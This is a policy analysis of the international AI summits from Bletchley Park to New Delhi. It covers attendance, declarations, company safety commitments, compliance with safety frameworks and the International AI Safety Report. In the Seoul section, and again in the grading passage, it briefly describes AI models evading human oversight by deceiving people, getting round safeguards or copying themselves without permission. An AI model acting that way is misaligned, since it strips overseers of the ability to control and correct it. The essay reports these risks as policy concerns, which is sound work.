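Three of Africa's 54 countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were on the participants list for Bletchley Park. Brazil was the only Latin American government on it, although the declaration also lists Chile. The Seoul participants list includes Rwanda but no Latin American country. Among the Seoul documents, only the ministers' statement includes Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Mexico. No African or Latin American government was in the leaders' group in either year.

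The UK government recorded concerns at Bletchley Park that developing countries might lack the technology to build AI systems but would still feel their effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI projects with innovators and institutions across Africa. The money is useful, but it treats African countries as recipients of help and gives them no say in how frontier models are tested.

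No Caribbean or Pacific island state was on either list, but small size alone did not exclude a country. Singapore, with about six million people, was in the leaders' group both times. It is rich, technically strong and on good terms with the other members, a combination most small states lack.

New Delhi did better, with Bhutan, Guyana, Mauritius, Seychelles and Sri Lanka all due to send a leader or deputy leader. Even so, 11 of the 20 people on India's list came from Europe, and the only African countries on it were Mauritius and Seychelles, two island states with fewer than 1.5 million people between them. Many developing countries sent delegations to this summit, the first held in the developing world, but rather few sent leaders. Travel costs, elections and Macron's and Modi's personal diplomacy might all have affected which leaders came.

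Russia is on neither the Bletchley Park nor the Seoul list, and neither list gives a reason. The organisers of a separate series of summits, on military AI, excluded Russia from their 2024 summit in Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The same motive seems likely here, since Britain was one of Ukraine's closest supporters and had invited Ukraine to take part. Russia's absence was a modest loss for frontier AI, because Russia has no developer comparable to the American or Chinese ones. Its absence would matter more for an agreement on misuse, such as cyber-attacks.

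Civil society groups complained more about the companies' access than about their own numbers. Just before the first summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak that the event was closed-door and marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. UKTN found in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also spoke with Sunak after the summit and had planned to stream the conversation online, according to The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

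The guest list supports only part of the complaint. It included critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the African human rights commission, but no trade union. Civil society representatives met the leaders on the second day, but the statement on testing lists only governments and companies as participants. The letter would have been easier to defend after the Seoul summit, where none of those three organizations was on the list.

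In New Delhi, chief executives had their own round table with government leaders. An analysis on the website TechPolicy.Press objected that this put multinational companies on a level with sovereign governments, while unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable. The companies hold the models, the test results and the staff who understand them, and a government can't arrange to test a model before release without its developer. That is a good reason to include companies when testing is on the agenda, but a weaker reason to include them in a private session on investment.

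### A small room or a large one

The case for a small meeting is that few countries and companies build frontier AI. If the danger comes from perhaps a dozen developers, the governments that can regulate them are the ones that need to agree, and every extra delegation adds a subject to the agenda and a possible veto. In a strong version of this argument, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues say that the summits' narrow focus may have saved years compared with building a new institution, and that the series would be largely pointless without the United States and China.

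Dennis and colleagues also explain why these summits might succeed with China where other forums have not. China sees the G7 and the OECD as Western clubs. The summits are the only AI forum besides the UN that it considers itself a founding member of, and the UN is a poor place for two rivals to work out technical details. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. If only countries with frontier developers could host, for example, most of the world would never get a turn, so they suggest pairing such a country with another as co-host.

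No Chinese official attended the small meetings of 2023 and 2024. Those meetings produced the most specific results of the series, including the plan for testing and, in Seoul, a statement of intent to link national safety institutes, but the agreements were among allies who already shared intelligence, defence ties or both. When China joined the ministers at Bletchley Park, the resulting text was much more general. Nobody has yet tried a small AI summit of leaders that includes both the United States and China, which is the test the argument for small meetings needs.

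Supporters of a large meeting can reply that AI can also hurt countries that don't build it. A model trained in California can help a criminal in Lagos or put people out of work in Manila, and those governments will have to deal with the consequences under their own laws. They are more likely to adopt common safety rules if they helped write them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in New Delhi against leaving the future of AI to a few countries or private interests. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, said in NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that in the long term, it is good for the world if people see AI as more than a race between two countries.

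Large meetings have a mixed record. In Paris, the United States and Britain did not join the final statement. In New Delhi, the United States and China joined 88 countries and organisations in endorsing a declaration, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found few binding commitments from the week, and IAPS notes that the declaration doesn't mention frontier AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is a little more hopeful, interpreting the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance.

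The number of participants is only one possible reason for the vaguer texts. Between Seoul and Paris the American government changed, and the new one was far less interested in international safety work. The hosts changed as well, and France and India both wanted to talk about investment. With only four summits and several changes at once, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence. Bletchley Park's two days allow a fair comparison because the host, week and subject were the same, and the smaller, friendlier group went further there.

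A single summit can also include both a large gathering and a small meeting. The New Delhi summit drew crowds, and its programme included an official meeting on the science of frontier AI safety that a Chinese delegate attended. Velasco and colleagues' two-track proposal would make this kind of arrangement standard, with governments rather than mostly experts in the smaller meeting. Their proposed list for that meeting includes China, so the first test would be whether the US government agreed to take part alongside it.

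## What the declarations say and who signed them

Governments endorsed one declaration at Bletchley Park, three texts in Seoul, one in Paris and one in New Delhi. These texts matter mainly as a record of what governments were willing to say together. On AI safety, they differ mostly in four ways: which severe risks from frontier AI the governments acknowledged, what they agreed about testing, whether they tried to set thresholds (levels of risk they would not accept without safeguards), and what they arranged to do next.

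| Text | Severe risks from frontier AI | Testing | Thresholds | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Developers responsible for it; governments to develop tools and metrics | None | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 2024 | None described | Possible joint work by safety institutes | None | A network of institutes; next summit in France |
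| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; escape from human oversight | Joint guidelines; outside evaluation of risky models | A plan to identify them | Proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None described | None | None | Other AI events during 2025 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None described | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None | Further cooperation, with no date |

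### Bletchley Park: a shared warning

The governments at Bletchley Park wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems worsening problems such as disinformation.

The declaration published by the UK government sets out a joint agenda in two parts. First, governments would identify the risks that worried all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Second, each would develop its own policies, with more openness from developers, ways to measure and test models, and enough public-sector expertise to use those methods. The governments also promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

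The Bletchley Declaration fell far short of setting common rules. The governments accepted that their approaches might differ and that each could classify risks according to its own laws and circumstances. They gave the developers of unusually powerful models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not say what should happen to a model that failed a test. The declaration does not cover military AI. But the United States, China, India and the EU did agree in writing that AI might cause catastrophic harm. No later summit declaration contains the word "catastrophic".

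### Seoul: a plan for thresholds

The leaders in Seoul adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The ministers adopted a separate statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains all three texts.

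The declaration mostly sets out general aims. Leaders wanted risk-based governance, with national systems that could work together, and they supported the G7's code of conduct for developers. They also wanted international cooperation on AI to promote democratic values and the rule of law. China would probably have resisted that language if it had been in the group.

The annex is more practical. It lists ways for safety institutes and similar bodies to cooperate, such as sharing information about what models can and can't do, monitoring harmful incidents, and building tests and data sets together. But the list opens with "These steps may include", so no institute had to take any of them.

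The ministers were more specific than their leaders, naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving real help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks.

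The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Crossing such a threshold would make safeguards essential but would not in itself ban the model. For example, a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would cross the threshold, but its developer might still release it with safeguards that reliably blocked such help.

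The UK government said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set limits beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would work out where risks become severe. The ministers' statement is more cautious, expressing only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. It does not say who would write the proposals or what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

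The ministers left two smaller gaps. They recognised a duty to establish frameworks for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that a company uses only internally. They also limited the passage on weapons to non-state actors, and so avoided the question of what governments might do with AI.

China did not endorse the ministers' statement, as MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported.

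### Paris: a different set of worries

The subject changed in Paris, where the signatories' priorities included avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work, making AI sustainable "for people and the planet", and better coordinating international governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. They also wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but listed these qualities after "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical".

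The main practical results concerned energy. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* mentions an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition for sustainable AI. On frontier AI, the signatories commended the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not address the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to discuss before this summit.

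The refusals were probably not a reaction to a last-minute surprise. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all the member states' delegations had voted for the EU to endorse the statement. The vote lasted only about a day, even though the Council extended it twice. Since the text was ready for 27 governments to approve, the United States and the United Kingdom presumably had access to it too.

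### Why the United States and Britain refused

In a speech of about 15 minutes, *Remarks* (2025), Vice President Vance told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety, and noted that an earlier meeting in the series had put safety in its name. He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration wanted AI to create jobs and make workers more productive.

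Vance aimed much of the speech at Europe. He complained about the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. With China's vice premier among the delegates, he also warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His best-known line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

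He also made a more substantial argument, that large established companies often call most loudly for safety rules, and that governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or protect those companies from new competitors. The concern is reasonable, since a big developer can afford lawyers and testing teams that a start-up can't. But it is an odd reason to reject the Paris statement, in which governments opposed market concentration and set no safety requirements for any company. The statement and the speech were also fairly close on work.

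So the Americans probably objected to something else. The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) cites reports that American officials disliked the declaration's wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive AI". This fits the report in The Times that they wanted no mention of the environment or the United Nations. Vance still called for international regulatory regimes that encourage AI rather than strangle it.

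In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister's office said, "This isn't about the US." The government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. If so, Britain refused to sign because the statement was too weak, while the United States apparently thought it went too far.

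Members of the House of Lords tried to find out more. In a parliamentary answer on 26 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), the minister Lord Vallance wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement, and then gave the same two reasons. In April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July, another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham by repeating the February explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, which makes it unlikely that Britain objected to the word "sustainable".

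Critics thought the decision would do more damage to Britain than to the statement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, titled its response *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (Full Fact, 2025). Britain had started the summit series 15 months earlier, so its absence from the signatories was conspicuous. Agence Europe called the statement "weakened" without the two countries, and the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* suggested that their refusal might be more significant than the text.

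Some people who agreed with Britain that the text was thin blamed the summit but didn't defend Britain's refusal to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. Britain could have signed the declaration and published a note on what it lacked, or offered a stronger text on security to a smaller group, as it had on the second day at Bletchley Park. But a government that thinks a declaration is empty has some reason not to sign it.

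A year after refusing to sign in Paris, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has nothing on global governance and one vague paragraph on security. By the standard it gave for its earlier refusal, it should have refused again. The government may have decided that another refusal would be too damaging. But this time the United States had also signed, which makes it harder to believe Britain's denial that its decision in Paris had anything to do with the Americans.

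### New Delhi: a text everyone could accept

India organised its declaration around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains the text and a list of endorsers.

In most of the paragraphs, the governments agree that something is desirable, such as cheaper access to computing or better training for workers, and then "take note" of a related voluntary project. In diplomacy, to take note of a document is to acknowledge that it exists without approving what is in it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The projects include a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful AI applications for other countries to copy.

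The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the concerns of the Bletchley Park summit. The governments say it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better. They recognise the value of voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation, as well as the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The words "risk", "safety", "harm" and "governance" do not occur in the declaration, while "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, counting "risk-based".

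India also avoided most of the wording that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. The declaration does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable" or mention the United Nations. It mentions the environment only in a paragraph on AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, which recommends more efficient systems. The governments promise to respect national sovereignty and laws. These choices look deliberate, though no published draft shows who asked for them.

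The declaration describes a gathering on 19 February, but on the 20th AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) still described the declaration as expected, and India announced the result on the 21st. During the delay, governments may have been negotiating the wording, or India may just have been waiting for more of them to sign. At Bletchley Park, by contrast, the text was ready on the first day.

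On 20 February, before the announcement, Michael Kratsios said on behalf of the United States, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control in the name of safety could lead to tyranny. He accused international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic.

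Kratsios favoured national rules written for particular sectors and uses, and said people would trust AI only if policy frameworks protected their interests. He wanted other countries to build "sovereign" AI with American technology, and the White House presented its position as a choice of "real AI sovereignty" over global governance.

The United States could endorse the New Delhi Declaration without much contradiction while rejecting global governance of AI, because the declaration's projects are all voluntary and no new body supervises them. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with another of Kratsios's statements, that putting a country's own people first did not mean joining efforts that were "purely symbolic". On safety, the declaration is little more than symbolic, but endorsing it required nothing of the United States and pleased the host, India, to which it hoped to sell AI.

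### Counting the signatures

The New Delhi total soon rose from 88 to 91. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the next three days. The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

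The number of signatories to the Paris declaration also changed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) puts it at 58 countries on the day. The French president's office said that day that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, and HCAMag counted 64 signatories of all kinds.

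| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU | India | France | Total and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023; 29 and the EU from 23 October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 27 countries and the EU, 22 May 2024 |
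| Paris statement | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 58 countries, with the EU and the African Union Commission, 11 February 2025; 64 signatories in a later count |
| New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 88 on 21 February 2026; 91 on 24 February 2026 |

A "no" in this table can mean that a country was not part of the meeting or that it attended and did not sign. China and India were not in the leaders' group in Seoul, so they had no chance to endorse its declaration. China attended the ministers' meeting there but did not sign, and the United States and Britain attended the Paris summit but refused to sign.

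### Did more signatures mean weaker texts?

The Paris and New Delhi texts have the most signatories and the least on frontier AI. The earlier texts don't follow this pattern. The Seoul ministers' statement has more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' declaration, and it is more specific about both risks and thresholds. The Bletchley Declaration has about as many signatories, including China, as the ministers' statement, and it contains the starkest warning of all.

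Paris also counts against the idea that governments gain signatures by dropping safety. The French declaration contained almost nothing on severe risks, yet the United States and Britain, the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not sign it. New Delhi fits the idea better. Both countries endorsed India's declaration, which contains hardly anything a government might object to, on safety or any other subject. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. It is probably fairer to say that a very long list of signatories requires a text without disputed content, and that by 2026 the risks of frontier AI had become disputed.

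There is still a reasonable case for India's approach. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, compared with three at Bletchley Park, and for many of them access to computing power and training is a more urgent problem than the behaviour of models they can't afford to build. The declaration reflects Modi's argument in Paris that the technology should be available to everyone, especially in developing countries. After the failure in Paris, the United States and China also endorsed the same declaration again, which may make it easier for the next host to get both into a negotiation.

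The loss of precision may also be smaller than a comparison of the texts suggests. The Seoul ministers wrote the most precise passage on thresholds in the series, but the next summit's statement contained no thresholds. If precise promises lead to so little, it might be worth giving them up for 60 more endorsements.

This last argument is only partly convincing. Even a broken promise gives others something to hold governments to, and the New Delhi text contains very little they could be held to. A wide base would also be more valuable if the new endorsers had agreed to even one sentence about severe risks. About two-thirds of the 91 had endorsed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' statement. If Swiss negotiators want a warning about frontier AI in the Geneva text, they will have to persuade most of those governments for the first time.

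## Other results of the summits: company commitments, a scientific report and safety institutes

Apart from their declarations, the summits' most important results for AI safety are company commitments, a scientific report and a network of state institutes that test models. All three began at Bletchley Park or in Seoul.

### Government testing after Bletchley Park

The smaller group at Bletchley Park agreed that governments would help test new frontier models, before and after release, instead of leaving this to the developers. Sunak issued this understanding as a chair's statement, so no company signed it. The statement did not specify which models governments would see, how long before release, or how much access they would have.

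Governments have since settled these points with developers one at a time. The American safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of that year the American and British institutes had tested new models from both companies before release. South Korea's institute signed with OpenAI in June 2026, after its American, British and Japanese counterparts, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The Korean agreement covers safety tests suited to the Korean language and exchanges of technical information.

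It is hard to say how much of this testing the summit caused, because two days before it opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary agreements remained in place. The summit probably mattered more for Britain, which had no comparable legal power over American developers.

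### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments got a more precise promise in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the 20.

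The companies made eight promises, of which the second and fourth are central. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and would check how close its models were to them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations it considered intolerable. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that safeguards kept the remaining risk below that level. If no safeguards could do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

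This goes further than anything governments have promised in the summit declarations, but the companies kept a lot of control. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive material. Signatories may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

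The commitments set only one firm deadline. By the Paris summit in February 2025, every signatory was to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it would keep these promises.

### How many companies complied

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published grades for the first 16 signatories. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. In the group's view, even the better frameworks had vague thresholds, though several dealt seriously with biological weapons, cyber-attacks and models that deceive their developers.

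Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to the December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and helped to popularise such frameworks. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts neither as a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories had published anything that qualified, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

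METR also compared what the 12 documents contain. Three of the elements it looked for correspond closely to the core promises.

| Signatory | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
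| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework | No framework | No framework |

So six of the 20 signatories had published all three elements 19 months after the first 16 signed. This measure is slightly harsh, since under the Seoul text a company may define its thresholds by estimates of risk instead of by what a model can do. The missing conditions for halting are harder to excuse, because every signatory promised to stop in the extreme case.

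A framework can also include an element yet commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score for each company on each criterion, with the supporting passage and the reasoning. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

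The gap is partly due to the standard used. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculated that a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The companies could therefore improve a great deal by using existing practices. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Most frameworks used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for the decision to pause.

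These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a May 2025 paper, found that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies were following their frameworks, and argued that independent reviewers should check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

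In the best-known dispute over the commitments, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour what it had signed in Seoul. The accusation concerned a single model and appeared in an open letter to the company's Demis Hassabis, which the campaign group PauseAI UK published on 29 August 2025. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, including MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

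Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and soon offered it to all its free users. It published the model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. Detailed test results came on 28 April. According to TIME, a Google manager had said in April that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish a model card when the model went into full production. The signatories replied that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, even if the company calls it experimental.

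The Seoul text sets no deadline for companies to report their tests, so Google has a better defence on timing than the letter suggests. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because every signatory had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. Google's April document mentioned external testers without naming them. The company confirmed only when TIME asked in August that it had given the model to the British institute, and that it had done so after the release.

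The Seoul commitments did not require Google to involve Britain, since they refer to a company's home government, which for Google is the US government. But Google and Google DeepMind were both present at Bletchley Park when governments and companies agreed on testing before release. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks.

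Other companies also took advantage of the room for interpretation in the commitments. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had not published a safety report when the letter appeared. The commitments cover only frontier AI, and companies decide which of their models count as frontier and when a release counts as deployment. A government could close these gaps by defining the terms, which is more or less what the parliamentarians asked Google to do.

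### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became capable of, for example, substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place, and pause development and deployment if it couldn't. The Seoul commitments follow much the same if-then logic.

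On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, because models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that the danger was high. Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

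*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, describes two further arguments the company made. The first was that a developer that paused while others continued would fall behind, leaving less careful companies in the lead. The second was that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

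Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It moved some stronger future measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more favourable as they studied the details. They point out that since 2024 the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They think openness about this is better than a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerously under-protected model more likely, and that competitors will copy the retreat without the added transparency.

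Whether the change breaks the Seoul commitments depends on which of two passages takes priority. The fourth promise says that a company will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't bring below its thresholds, and Anthropic's policy no longer implies that it would stop. But the text also lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Anthropic did. If an explanation is enough, any signatory can abandon the promise to halt by publishing its reasons.

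Other companies have moved in the same direction. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies that had published all three core elements the previous December. The index didn't grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

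Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and a B- for its safety framework. The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI and several of its reviewers share its worries, so the grades may be harsh. Mistral AI, which got an F, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

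### What the Seoul summit added

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the three best-known frameworks without needing a summit deadline. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The officials who arranged the commitments drew on these documents, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Google and other companies had also pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than existing ones, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

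The summit made more difference to the companies that followed. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and xAI published a draft. The Paris summit almost certainly had something to do with this. Some of these companies might have produced a framework anyway, but probably later and without a common list of contents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI later required signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The summit helped turn the practice of a few companies into something legislators could treat as normal.

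Later summits have not added to the promises on thresholds. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 have two parts. Companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, Fortune reported, and to work on evaluating models in more languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the usage data as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Such evidence may be valuable, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

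The newest safety pledges were made outside the summit series. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December several developers accepted ten principles for responsible AI that the Ditchley Foundation had drafted after King Charles III invited the developers to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Neither text has as wide a range of signatories as the Seoul commitments, which companies from China, the Gulf, South Korea and France also signed.

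### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a review of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. People usually compare it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, but the AI report is smaller and quicker, and governments don't approve its summary line by line.

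Independent experts write the report, and the British institute provides the secretariat. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Bengio and the writers have the final say on the content, so governments have a stake in the report but cannot veto it. China and the United States each nominated a panel member from the start, so the project included both countries when the leaders' sessions did not.

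| Edition | Date | Writers and advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, just before Seoul | 75 experts; advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025, just before Paris | 96 experts; advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | The same project, on recent changes |
| Second full report | February 2026, just before New Delhi | More than 100 experts; advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations |

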